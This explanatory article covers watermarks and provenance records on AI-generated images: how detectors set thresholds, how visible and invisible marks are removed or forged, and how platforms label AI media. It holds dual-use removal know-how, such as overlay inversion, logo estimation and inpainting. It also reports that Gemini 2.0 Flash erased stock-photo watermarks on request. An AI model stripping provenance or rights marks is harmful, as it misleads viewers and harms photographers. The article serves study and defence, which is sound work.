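# Removing watermarks from AI-generated images, and the market for tools that do it

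## The marks on AI images and how they are read

AI image generators make new images from written descriptions or existing pictures, and the results can pass for photographs. The companies behind the larger generators therefore mark their output so that viewers, newsrooms and social media platforms can tell that a machine made it. Watermark removers are apps, websites and paid services that offer to take these marks off. A mark may be a logo in the corner, a signed note in the file or a pattern hidden in the pixels, and its type determines who can read it and what a tool must do to remove it.

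### Three marks and a record

A visible mark is a logo or a few words laid over the picture to inform viewers, who can read it without software. OpenAI used visible marks on videos from Sora, a generator it closed in April 2026. It said in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that every video carried one at launch. Six months later, in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), it said only that "many" did, and by then the mark moved and included the creator's name.

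Provenance metadata is information about an image's origin, stored in the file alongside the pixels. The main standard is Content Credentials, which an industry coalition called C2PA maintains. The generator writes a manifest recording where the image came from and signs it cryptographically, so that later tampering can be detected. Anyone with software that supports the standard can read the manifest, which can hold far more detail than a watermark. A manifest does not in itself show that an image is AI-generated, because camera manufacturers and news organisations use the same standard to certify their own material, as OpenAI explains on an undated help page. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, point out that the cryptographic binding breaks when the file's bytes change, so a screenshot, a resize or a platform's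 upload process can leave the image without its provenance record.

An invisible watermark is meant to outlast that. It consists of small changes to the pixels that people do not notice but that a matching detector, a program built for that pattern, can pick up. Whoever holds the detector decides who can read the watermark. A company may keep the detector in-house, lend it to partners or put it behind a public website. The best documented case is SynthID, a family of invisible watermarks from Google DeepMind. OpenAI now uses SynthID and C2PA metadata together. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* reports OpenAI's reasoning that the watermark is more durable and the metadata more informative. A watermark can also lead back to lost metadata if its hidden bits hold a key under which someone has stored the manifest. C2PA calls this link a soft binding.

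A fourth kind of record stays with the provider. A company can log what its generator makes and store a fingerprint of each image, a short numerical summary computed from the content. To check a suspect picture, the company computes its fingerprint and searches for a near match. OpenAI said it kept internal reverse-image and audio search tools of this kind for Sora. Only the provider can run the search, but the file contains nothing to remove.

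Fingerprinting produces more false matches as the archive grows. Kazempourradi and colleagues searched a registry of 98,985 images with a threshold that let through one wrong pairing in ten million. Even at that strict setting, about one in every hundred unregistered images looked up would produce a false match. The best fingerprint they tested still recognised 75.5% of altered copies at that threshold, and the best one licensed for commercial use recognised 65.0%. Storage also costs money. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) suggest in *SynthID-Image*, Google DeepMind's account of its own system, that a provider may have to keep fingerprints for only a limited period. The law firm Freshfields notes that the final EU code of practice on marking treats fingerprinting and internal logging as optional.

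### Where an invisible watermark goes in

SynthID is a post-hoc watermark, meaning that a separate program adds the pattern after the generator finishes the image. Gowal and colleagues write that Google chose this design because one scheme can cover every present and future model, and engineers can update it or switch it off without changing the generator. The drawback is that any change to a finished image slightly reduces its quality.

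The alternative is to build the mark into generation itself. Most current generators are diffusion models, which begin with random noise and clean it up step by step into a compressed version of an image; a final component, the decoder, turns that into pixels. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, a survey of the field, describe two places to intervene:

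- **The model's weights.** The developer retrains part of the model so that everything it produces carries the mark. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, did this to the decoder alone, in about a minute on one graphics processor. They had open models in mind. Anyone who runs an open model can simply leave out a separate marking step, whereas a mark in the decoder comes with the picture.
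- **The starting noise.** The generator begins from noise that contains a hidden pattern, and the detector runs the generation process backwards to estimate that noise and look for it. Some of these schemes cost no image quality at all, but Gowal and colleagues object that they can reduce the variety of a model's output and that running a diffusion model in reverse is expensive for a detector that may have to check much of what people share online.

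Cao and colleagues favour marks built into generation and call post-hoc marks highly susceptible to distortion. They also class SynthID as built-in, which Google's own paper contradicts. Their criticism of post-hoc marks looks too harsh as a general verdict. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 25 configurations of post-hoc image watermarks, and the 18 that met their entry standard all survived ordinary compression, resizing, blurring and brightness changes. Results varied more under cropping. When only the central quarter of the picture remained, several marks could be read no more accurately than by guessing, while 96% of another's bits were still read correctly. Their watermark tests left out deliberate attacks, so the results don't show whether the marks would survive one.

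### What a stronger mark costs

Every invisible watermark has to balance how hard it is to see, how much alteration it survives and how many bits it holds. Gowal and colleagues treat this as the central trade-off in the design of SynthID. The benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues measures fidelity in decibels, where a higher number means a marked image closer to the original, and robustness as bit accuracy, the share of hidden bits that the detector reads correctly. Bit accuracy has a floor of 50%, because guessing gets half the bits right.

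Strengthening the PixelSeal watermark helps it survive ordinary JPEG compression but lowers image fidelity. At its faintest setting, fidelity was 51.6 decibels and 90.7% of the watermark's bits survived. A somewhat stronger setting kept 98.8% at 48.3 decibels, and the strongest kept 99.9% at 40.1 decibels. Adding bits also reduces the share that survives. Video Seal hides 256 bits, and ChunkySeal, a scaled-up version of it, hides 1,024. At almost the same fidelity, Video Seal kept 99.7% of its bits after compression and ChunkySeal kept 93.4%. ChunkySeal's figure fell to 78.9% on the most difficult group of photographs.

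Logos, pixel art, sparse drawings and nearly uniform images have few places to hide a watermark, and Gowal and colleagues say that a provider can reasonably decide not to mark some of them. An image from a generator that uses watermarks may therefore never have had one.

### How a detector decides

A detector almost never recovers the hidden code exactly, so someone has to decide how close a match must be to count. Two rates describe the result. The true positive rate is the share of marked images the detector correctly reports as marked, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked images it wrongly reports as marked.

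Fernandez and colleagues give a case simple enough to work through. Their generator hides the same 48 bits, a string of ones and zeros, in every image. The detector reads 48 bits out of whatever image it receives and counts how many agree with that string. On an unmarked image the readout has nothing to do with the code, so each bit agrees with probability one half, like a coin toss, and the count usually lands near 24. The probability that an unmarked image reaches at least k matches out of n is

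P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i bits out of n. With n = 48 and k = 41, about 88 million of the 281 trillion possible readouts qualify, which makes roughly 3 false positives in 10 million. A threshold of 40 would let through 1.7 in a million. Fernandez and colleagues wanted no more than one in a million, so they set the bar at 41.

Such strictness makes sense for a large platform. At a billion uploads a day, a false-alarm rate of 3 in 10 million means about 300 false alarms. Fernandez and colleagues compared this with the best detector they knew of that relied on statistical traces instead of a watermark. In 2023 that detector caught half of the generated images and wrongly flagged one real image in a hundred, or 10 million a day at the same volume.

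But the same strictness makes the mark easier to defeat. The detector requires 41 of the 48 bits (85%) to match, so a remover only has to spoil eight bits, not scramble the code until the readout is no better than guessing. The other 40 bits, 83% of the code, still match. An investigator with one suspect picture might well find that persuasive, but an automatic check with a fixed threshold does not report it.

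The margin shrinks further when a company gives each customer a separate code to identify who made an image. Each additional code makes it more likely that an unmarked image will falsely match one of them, so the threshold has to rise. For 1,000 customers, Fernandez and colleagues had to raise it to 44 matching bits, and an image with five wrong bits falls below that.

The match threshold depends heavily on the length of the code. For each length, the table gives the lowest threshold that keeps chance matches to one in a million or fewer. The 48-bit row is the worked example, and the others come from Kazempourradi and colleagues.

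| Hidden bits | Matches required | Share of the code | False positives per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30 | 94% | 1.2 |
| 48 | 41 | 85% | 3.1 |
| 64 | 51 | 80% | 9.4 |
| 100 | 74 | 74% | 8.3 |
| 256 | 167 | 65% | 6.2 |
| 1,024 | 589 | 58% | 8.3 |

The reason is the same one that makes a long run of coin tosses come out closer to half heads than a short run. The number of chance matches typically varies by half the square root of the code's length, which is about 3.5 bits for a 48-bit code and 8 bits for a 256-bit one. Both thresholds are just under five times that spread above the halfway mark, but this distance is a much smaller share of the longer code. No threshold is strict enough for a 16-bit code, since even a perfect match occurs by chance once in 65,536 tries.

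So the same bit accuracy can mean that an attack succeeded or failed, depending on the length of the code. If an attack leaves 80% of the bits correct, a 48-bit watermark has about 38 matches, too few for the detector to find it, while a 256-bit watermark has about 205, far above the 167 required for detection.

An average can also hide failures. ChunkySeal kept 93.4% of its bits on average after compression and needs only 58% to be recognised, yet about 6% of the images fell below that threshold because the damage was concentrated in a few of them. Recognising a known code is also much easier than reading an unknown one. At the setting where PixelSeal kept 98.8% of its bits, every image passed the threshold test, but the detector recovered all 256 bits in only 32% of them. A company that uses the hidden bits as a lookup key needs the whole key, or an error-correcting code that repairs the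 damage.

Error correction can also cause false alarms. TrustMark, a watermark with built-in error correction, has a detector that reports a mark whenever it can correct the bits it reads into any valid message. This sometimes works on random bits, and the detector reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of the benchmark's unmarked images, depending on the variant. When Kazempourradi and colleagues checked the same bits against the specific code they expected, there were no false alarms.

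All these calculations assume that the bits a detector reads from an unmarked image are random and independent, like fair coin flips, and they may not be. Fernandez and colleagues found that the bits their detector read from ordinary photographs were biased and correlated, and they had to add a correction before the formula applied. Kazempourradi and colleagues found a close fit for PixelSeal, but they tested only 85 images. They calculate that it would take 3,688 unmarked images with no false positives to show, by observation alone, that the false positive rate is below one in a thousand.

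For Google's SynthID, Gowal and colleagues treat detecting a mark and reading its bits as separate problems. They compare an image's detection score with the scores of a large set of images known to be unmarked, and set the threshold according to how rarely the unmarked images score as high. The detector can also abstain in doubtful cases. Because Google does not rely on the coin-toss model, the 85% in the worked example does not show how much damage SynthID can take.

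### Loss, removal and forgery

Cropping a picture, taking a screenshot of it, or sending it through a messaging app that recompresses it can remove a mark by accident. Engineers usually use "robustness" to mean resistance to this kind of accidental damage, and most benchmarks measure it. Someone removing a watermark deliberately can look for the change that damages it most and the picture least, so a mark that survives every ordinary edit may still be removed by one designed for the purpose. High scores for resisting accidental damage, including those of Kazempourradi and colleagues, are therefore at best an upper limit on security.

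Forgery is the opposite of removal: someone adds a false AI mark to an image that the system identified by the mark did not make, for example to discredit a real photograph. Removal makes the detector miss an AI image, while forgery causes a false alarm. Raising the detection threshold makes forgery harder but removal easier, so a threshold is a poor defence against both at once. Gowal and colleagues propose a second check for forgery, which accepts an image as genuine output only if it carries the right watermark and also matches a fingerprint in the provider's records.

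### Which generators mark what in late 2026

Google puts SynthID on all the imagery its own models produce, according to Gowal and colleagues. It had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to Google figures cited in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). Since August, Google has let users remove the visible mark, but SynthID stays, according to *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026).

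According to OpenAI's help page, images from ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the company's API carry both C2PA metadata and SynthID, which OpenAI adopted in May 2026. Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao also use SynthID. Cao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta combines visible and invisible marks with labels that follow the C2PA standard.

Reading the marks became much easier in early October 2026, when Google opened its detector website to anyone who signs in. Rijo dates the opening to 6 October; Google's own post, Kohli's (2026) *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, is dated 7 October. When Google announced the site in 2025, in *SynthID Detector*, journalists and researchers had to join a waiting list. The site limits daily use, bans automated bulk checks, and recognises marks only from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Romero (2026) reports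 in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that Apple's models will follow "soon". OpenAI runs a separate public checker, which looks for both C2PA metadata and SynthID in images, audio files and PDFs from its own tools.

A positive result on Google's site means that a model with SynthID probably made or edited the file, so a real photograph with one AI retouch can produce a positive result. A negative result is weaker evidence. The image may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID or didn't yet use it when the image was made, or the image may have since lost its watermark. The detector returns the same answer in each case.

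## How a visible mark is removed

Removing a visible mark succeeds when a viewer can't tell that the picture ever had one. The difficulty depends mostly on where the mark is and how much of the picture shows through it. A logo in the corner can be cropped out. A semi-transparent logo only tints the pixels beneath it, so anyone who knows the logo exactly can calculate their original values. A solid logo hides the pixels completely, so the remover has to fill the area with plausible content, which is called inpainting.

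### Cropping

Cropping out a visible mark takes no special software. DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator from 2022, put a small colour code in the bottom right corner of its images. *A Baseline Method for Removing Invisible Image Watermarks using Deep Image Prior* (Liang, Li and Sun, 2025) reproduces an example. If the top of such a mark is 40 pixels above the lower edge of an image 1,000 pixels high, cropping it out removes 4% of the picture. The remaining pixels are unchanged, so there is no smudge to reveal the edit, though an invisible watermark may well survive in them.

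Cropping doesn't work on a mark across the middle of the picture. Stock photo agencies, which sell licences for photographs and show marked previews online, often place their logos there. The logos are semi-transparent so that customers can still judge the photograph, but this makes them vulnerable to another removal method.

### Undoing a transparent overlay

Software lays a semi-transparent logo over a picture by taking a weighted average of the two at each pixel:

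marked pixel = a × logo + (1 − a) × original

Here a is the logo's opacity, from 0 (absent) to 1 (solid), and brightness runs from 0 for black to 255 for white. In a colour image the same sum applies to red, green and blue separately. Rearranging it gives the original:

original = (marked pixel − a × logo) / (1 − a)

If a white logo (255) at an opacity of 0.4 covers a pixel with the value 100, the marked pixel is 0.4 × 255 + 0.6 × 100 = 102 + 60 = 162. Reversing the calculation gives (162 − 102) / 0.6 = 100, the original value. Some other starting values come back one level off because image files store whole numbers, but nobody would see the difference.

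If the logo is nearly solid, with a = 0.95, the marked pixel should be 242.25 + 5 = 247.25, which the file stores as 247. The inverse then gives (247 − 242.25) / 0.05 = 95 instead of the original 100, so rounding alone causes an error of five levels. All 256 possible original values share the 14 stored values from 242 to 255, so most of the detail is permanently lost.

Compression makes the original image harder to recover, because dividing by (1 − a), where a is the mark's opacity, magnifies any error in the marked pixel. The error is multiplied by about 1.7 at an opacity of 0.4 and by 20 at 0.95. At 0.95, a compression error of two levels, which nobody would notice in the marked image, becomes an error of 40 levels in the restored one. Nearly opaque marks therefore need inpainting.

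Marks on stock photographs are much fainter than that. In *On the Effectiveness of Visible Watermarks* (2017), Dekel, Rubinstein and colleagues estimated opacities of 0.17 to 0.45 for the logos of four agencies, so inversion would magnify errors less than twofold. The difficulty is estimating the logo precisely enough. They found that an error of as little as two brightness levels could leave a visible trace of the logo, especially over smooth areas such as sky.

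### A logo repeated across many images

A single watermarked image gives one equation per pixel for three unknowns: the logo, its opacity and the original image. Dekel and colleagues at Google were the first to show that all three can be estimated from a large collection of images with the same logo.

However many colour images are used, the equations for each pixel have four more unknown values than known ones, because each image adds three of both and the logo's three colour values and its opacity are also unknown. Dekel and colleagues made up the shortfall with assumptions about logos and photographs. The logo stays the same across the collection, whereas sharp edges in different photographs rarely fall in the same place, so an edge that appears at the same point in most of the images belongs to the logo. Taking the median across the collection keeps the logo's outline and suppresses the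 photographs. *Making Visible Watermarks More Effective* (Dekel and Rubinstein, 2017), a post on Google's research blog, describes the logo as the signal and the images as the noise. A further calculation separates the logo's colour from its opacity.

In tests on collections of 285 to 3,000 preview images from the four agencies, a few hundred pictures were enough to work out a logo. This took between five minutes and almost two hours, after which the program could remove the logo from any other image in a minute or less. An AI generator that stamps an identical logo on every picture creates the same weakness.

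The obvious defence is to vary the logo from one image to the next. Dekel and colleagues tried this on 1,000 ordinary photographs with two logos of their own, Copyright and CVPR17. The table compares the restored pictures with the unmarked originals. Lower fidelity or higher structural error, which measures damage to local patterns, means the removal worked less well.

| Variation between images | Copyright: fidelity (dB) | Copyright: structural error | CVPR17: fidelity (dB) | CVPR17: structural error |
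|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 0.038 | 32.7 | 0.073 |
| Random position | 36.4 | 0.039 | 32.8 | 0.087 |
| Random opacity, up to 20 levels | 33.2 | 0.063 | 31.8 | 0.066 |
| Random warping, up to 1 pixel | 31.2 | 0.085 | 32.1 | 0.096 |

Moving the logo around hardly helps, since the program still finds it in at least 93% of the images. Warping its shape by a pixel or less does the most structural damage to the result, because the remover has to work out a different distortion for every image. Viewers barely notice the warping, and Dekel and colleagues proposed it as the defence. The evidence is uneven, though, since warping lowered the quality of the result by five decibels with one logo and by less than one with the other. Dekel and Rubinstein said they couldn't guarantee that nobody would find a way round it.

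Warping also protects only against someone trying to recover the logo. It doesn't stop a program from painting over the area, and removal methods have since moved toward this approach.

### Inpainting

Dekel and colleagues mention an early inpainting method, from 2004, that needed a person to outline the mark and couldn't handle large ones. In 2017 they still considered automatic removal from a single image extremely difficult.

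Within a couple of years, neural networks could remove a mark without a collection of images bearing the same logo, because they had learned what logos in general look like. They are usually trained on pairs of marked and clean images until they can predict where the mark is and what lies behind it. *Blind Visible Watermark Removal with Morphological Dilation* (2025) traces this method to work by Hertz and colleagues in 2019. *Visible Watermark Removal via Self-calibrated Localization and Background Refinement* (2021) added a second pass to clean up the first result.

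If a removal network underestimates the extent of the mark, it leaves parts of it behind. Training requires clean originals, which researchers don't have for marked pictures collected from a site such as Shutterstock, so they typically add marks to clean pictures themselves. A network trained on these artificial logos may do worse on real ones.

Many marks are too opaque to invert cleanly but still let some of the picture show through. Newer methods use what is visible and fill in the rest. *Removing Interference and Recovering Content Imaginatively for Visible Watermark Removal* (2023) first separates the mark from the picture, then restores the background from whatever shows through and from the surroundings. *Bridging Knowledge Gap Between Image Inpainting and Large-Area Visible Watermark Removal* (2025) feeds the traces of background under a transparent mark into an existing inpainting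 model. It trains with deliberately inaccurate outlines of the mark so that a poor guess at the edges does less harm.

The latest method, described by Kheirandish and Fridovich-Keil (2026) in *Support-guided OOD Removal with Diffusion*, needs no examples of marks, only the location of the mark and a diffusion model trained on clean pictures. The program first inpaints the area several times to get different guesses at the clean picture. It subtracts a guess from the marked picture to estimate the mark, refines that estimate, and subtracts it from the marked picture to get a better guess. It repeats this until the guesses stop getting closer together. On several benchmarks it did better than networks trained on pairs for the particular job, although those networks still did better when the test marks resembled the ones in their training.

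*MarkCleaner* (2026) describes a remover for invisible watermarks that can also fill in a visible mark if the user outlines it. The remover works less well on large unbroken marks, because its training covered only small scattered gaps.

All of these programs guess at whatever the mark hid completely, so a face or a line of text behind a solid logo may be replaced with a different one. This is a serious flaw for someone who wants the original photograph. It matters much less to someone passing off an AI image as real, because the scene never existed and the filled-in area only has to look right.

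General image models have since made specialised programs unnecessary. In March 2025 users found that Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model that was free to try, would erase the marks from stock photographs when they asked it to in words. Digital Camera World's *AI could be stealing your photos in more ways than one* (2025) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused such requests. Android Central's *Looks like Gemini Flash 2.0 lets you remove watermarks from pictures* (2025) reported that Gemini struggled with some semi-transparent marks and with marks covering much of the picture, and quoted a user who said that Gemini had begun to refuse. The difficulties of an early 2025 model are a poor guide to what models can do now, and a company's policy of refusing applies only to people who use its model.

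### A moving mark on video

Dekel and colleagues note that older programs for removing logos from video relied on the fact that content covered by the logo in one frame may be visible in another. With a fixed logo, this happens only if the camera or the subject moves, because otherwise the logo hides the same part of the scene for the whole clip.

A moving mark like Sora's is harder for a viewer to overlook, and no single crop can remove it from every frame without losing much of the picture. But as the mark moves, it uncovers what it hid. If it drifts by its own width every two seconds across a still scene, at 30 frames a second, each point it covers reappears within 60 frames, and the remover can copy the missing pixels instead of inventing them.

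Copying works less well when the scene changes. The frames before and after may show a speaker's mouth in a different position, so the program has to follow the motion or invent the missing part. Small errors are also more noticeable on video than in a still image. If a program repairs each frame separately, its guesses differ slightly from one frame to the next, and the repaired patch flickers. *Erase the Mark, Preserve the Motion* (2026) reports this problem with image methods applied to video. Its experiments concern invisible watermarks, but the cause is the same. The paper's proposed method processes the whole sequence at once and scored 9.34% higher on measures of motion quality than the best competing method.

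Flicker hasn't prevented removal in practice. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* reported in October 2025 that three websites took the mark off Sora 2 videos in seconds. For *RobustSora*, a study of how far detection software relies on logos, Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) removed the marks from clips made by Sora 2, Pika, KLing and other generators. They checked the 6,500 videos in their collection by hand. In a control test, flaws left by inpainting accounted for at most two percentage points of the change in the detectors' accuracy.

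### Visible marks designed by training

Some researchers think a different kind of visible mark could be harder to remove. Liang and colleagues tested marks that neural networks design. One network learns to spread a pattern over the whole image, a second learns to read it, and training rewards patterns that survive damage to the image. Most marks of this type are nearly invisible, but StegaStamp, the most conspicuous in their tests, shifts colours enough for people to notice. It contains no logo or words, so viewers who notice the shift don't learn that it is a watermark.

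Liang and colleagues took 2,000 ordinary photographs and 2,000 AI images, marked them with six different watermarks, and tried nine ways of getting each past its detector. The attacker knew nothing about how the watermark worked but could check results against the detector. For each method, they searched for the best-looking picture in which the detector no longer found the watermark.

Their own method fits an untrained neural network to the marked picture. Such a network reproduces broad shapes before fine detail, so partway through it may have captured the picture but not yet the watermark. The table compares this method with DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The figures show how close each image is to the unmarked original, for ordinary photographs and a detector that requires 75% of the bits to match.

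| Watermark | Marked image (dB) | After Liang and colleagues' method (dB) | After DiffPure (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| rivaGAN | 40.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| TrustMark | 40.5 | 15.9 | 29.1 |
| RoSteALS | 30.8 | 12.1 | 24.9 |
| StegaStamp | 28.3 | 14.0 | 23.8 |

Liang and colleagues' method left an average error of about 5 brightness levels out of 255 against rivaGAN, which hides its watermark in fine detail, and about 51 levels against StegaStamp, enough to ruin the picture. Most of the other methods, including JPEG compression and brightness changes, failed on a large share of the StegaStamp images or ruined them. DiffPure got past the detector, but with an error of about 16 levels and visible damage.

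Visibility only partly explains how well a mark resists removal. TrustMark is almost as hard to see as rivaGAN, yet it held up nearly as well as StegaStamp against Liang and colleagues' method. They suspect that TrustMark alters the broad shapes in an image, which the network copies early along with the picture. The more conspicuous mark did have an advantage against DiffPure, which left the StegaStamp images about five decibels worse than the TrustMark ones.

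Liang and colleagues conclude that such marks may be too weak to protect copyright, because a thief can still use a damaged copy. They say the marks could help against misinformation, because either the detector finds the mark or the picture looks so odd that viewers become suspicious. Expecting viewers to become suspicious seems optimistic on social media, where many genuine pictures are blurred or heavily compressed.

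StegaStamp also discolours the picture for honest users. Its images differ from the originals by about 10 levels on average before anyone attacks them.

### Why companies choose small corner logos

A stock agency wants its preview to be unusable because it sells the clean version, but the image from an AI generator is the finished product. A large logo across the middle or a tint over the whole image would be harder to remove, but it would spoil the image for the customer. A small logo in the corner leaves the picture usable and shows viewers of the original file that it is AI-generated, but it is easy to remove.

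Google now lets Gemini users remove the visible mark from the images, videos and songs they generate, except in countries whose laws require one, according to Thurrott's *Google Gemini Users Can Now Hide Watermarks on Their AI Generated Media* (2026). Search Engine Journal found that the help page for Flow, Google's video editor, still listed visible marks for videos made in India, South Korea and Vietnam. Ammon News' *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermark* (2026) observed that visible marks often make content less useful for professional and creative work. Josh Woodward, the vice president in charge of Gemini, called the decision to make them optional "a balance here between creative control and safety".

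## How provenance metadata is lost, and what platforms check

Removing a visible mark requires at least cropping the image, but provenance metadata can disappear without anyone trying to remove it, because many ordinary ways of copying an image leave the metadata behind. Whether people on social media then learn that the image is AI-generated depends on what the platform checks for at upload.

### What the signed record contains

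According to an explainer from C2PA, a Content Credentials manifest can state when and where a file was made, which tools changed it and how, and whether AI was used. The manifest also contains a hash, a short code that software computes from the image data. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.

The generator signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The checking software recomputes the image's hash, verifies the signature and checks that the signer is on a trusted list. If all three checks pass, neither the image nor the manifest has changed since that signer signed them.

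A signature doesn't make the record true, because a company can sign a false statement as easily as a correct one. The reader still has to trust the signer to be truthful and to keep the key safe. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), warns that an ordinary offline camera isn't secure enough for its signature to deserve high confidence.

A signature cannot keep a manifest attached to an image. Editing the manifest makes the signature check fail, but deleting it removes the signature too, and the file then looks like one that never had a manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a manifest "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without Content Credentials, because using the standard is optional.

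### One image from generator to feed

An image generated by ChatGPT carries a manifest and a SynthID watermark, but one from another generator might have no manifest to lose. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) examined the output of ten popular tools in September 2026. Six attached Content Credentials, three attached only ordinary unsigned metadata, and one, Luma, had only a visible mark.

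Saving the original file should preserve the manifest, although OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists downloading as a step where metadata can be lost. Converting the file to another format can also remove the manifest. If the user crops the picture in an editor that doesn't support the standard, the manifest may stay in the file, but its hash no longer matches the image.

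A screenshot always loses the manifest, because the phone or computer makes a new file from only the colours on the screen. SynthID is part of those colours, so it usually carries over. OpenAI says on its help page that the watermark should withstand screenshots and light edits, but that heavy cropping or compression can make it undetectable.

The user now sends the original file to a friend through a messaging app. Apps that shrink photos to save data write a new file, and software that wasn't built for Content Credentials may not copy the manifest into it. OpenAI's help page lists sharing among the steps that can strip metadata but doesn't name the apps that do.

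Social platforms typically make their own compressed copies of an uploaded picture in several sizes. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a clip with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. None kept the credentials or let users see them.

Rijsbosch and colleagues found much the same a year later when they downloaded their own test posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checkers could still read. TikTok consistently wrote a new record of its own AI label into the file, and some YouTube downloads had Content Credentials too. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms preserve the details of where an image was edited and let users download the full manifest.

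A platform can read the manifest when an image is uploaded and label the post before discarding the manifest, so viewers of the post don't necessarily lose the information. The loss matters more when somebody saves the image from that post and uploads it elsewhere, because the next platform has no manifest to read.

### Looking up a lost record

C2PA's remedy for lost metadata is the soft binding. An invisible watermark in the image holds an identifier, which software can use to find a copy of the manifest in an online repository. Software can also find the copy from a fingerprint of the image, without a watermark.

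In a document on this lookup system, C2PA gives the example of an illustrator who uses AI to draw a famous monument being destroyed by a flood. Someone posts a screenshot of the drawing as news. The platform strips whatever metadata is left, but a reader's browser finds the watermark, retrieves the manifest and flags the picture as AI-generated.

For that to work, the generator must have stored the manifest in a repository that still holds it. The browser must check for the right watermark and query the right repository. It must also recover the whole identifier, which can fail even when the watermark is still detectable.

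A recovered manifest is also weaker evidence than one that never left the file. Its hash describes the original image and won't match a screenshot, so the browser can't confirm that the picture is unaltered. Somebody could also copy the watermark from one image to another, attaching the wrong history to the second image. C2PA suggests storing a fingerprint in the manifest and comparing it with the picture being checked.

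Young and colleagues nevertheless consider a watermark that leads to a signed manifest good enough for high confidence. They modelled 60 combinations of metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, and according to The Decoder only 20 reached that level. All 20 involved either a valid manifest in the file or a watermark pointing to a stored one. Fingerprints didn't qualify on their own, and the researchers would keep them for manual investigations, partly because large archives are expensive to search. They also call for more research on the repositories, including whether to combine them in one central collection.

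In May 2026, C2PA's list of approved lookup methods had 28 entries from companies including Adobe, Digimarc and Microsoft, and 21 of them work on images. SynthID was not on the list. OpenAI presents it as a backup signal for images that have lost their manifest and doesn't describe it as a way to retrieve one.

Platforms seem to use stored manifests far less than they could. Rijsbosch and colleagues reviewed how Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube say they detect AI content, and none of the four mentioned looking them up.

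### What platforms label

To measure how often platforms act on the marks that do reach them, several audits have uploaded AI media and counted the labels. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, did this on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in October 2025 and again in March 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files from their ten generators on 21 September 2026, seven weeks after the EU's marking rules began to apply.

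| Audit | Uploads | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 of 8 (YouTube) |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 (33%); best was Pinterest, 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos on 5 platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on 4 platforms | 36 (61%): Instagram 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 |

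YouTube's notice, the one success in The Washington Post's test, was easy to miss. It was in the video's description, where viewers had to click to find it, and it called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI.

In Indicator's first audit, Google and Meta regularly failed to label media from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only the videos made with its own tool. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally.

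By March 2026 every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC, the news industry body that maintains a widely used metadata standard, examined why platforms still missed so many AI labels. Meta AI put its AI tag in ordinary IPTC metadata, while OpenAI and Google put theirs inside a C2PA manifest and used different versions of the specification. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary tag. LinkedIn read only C2PA, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest checked for both but couldn't interpret Google's more complex manifest. The metadata was present in these cases, but the generator and the platform used different formats. IPTC recommends that generators write the tag in both places.

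Indicator found that the device used for the upload also made a difference. Meta's generator was not adding Content Credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

The September test covered more generators and gave similar results. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no machine-readable signal in Luma's two files, and leaving them out raises the overall rate only slightly, to 34 of 52 uploads (65%). TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, and it had joined the C2PA steering committee in July, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). TikTok still missed both OpenAI files and the one from Runway, a video and image generator, although both companies' output carried Content Credentials.

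Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% is harder to interpret because the two audits used different files. The wider choice of generators doesn't fully explain it, though. Indicator had used media from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in September Instagram labelled all five files from those companies. Instagram has probably begun to read C2PA metadata since March, but five files from a single account on one day are weak evidence.

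All these tests used files that came straight from a generator, so they probably overstate how often platforms label what people post. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected public posts and examined 500 by hand. Among those found through searches for sensitive topics such as war, floods and politicians, they identified 43 realistic fakes, and only 14 (33%) had a platform label. They couldn't tell how many of the other 29 had lost their metadata before the upload. The true rate may be lower still, because they counted a post as AI-generated only when they saw clear signs of it and may have missed the most convincing fakes.

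A label may also be hard to see. In the full set of 10,722 posts that the 500 came from, 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description.

### Why platforms check metadata first

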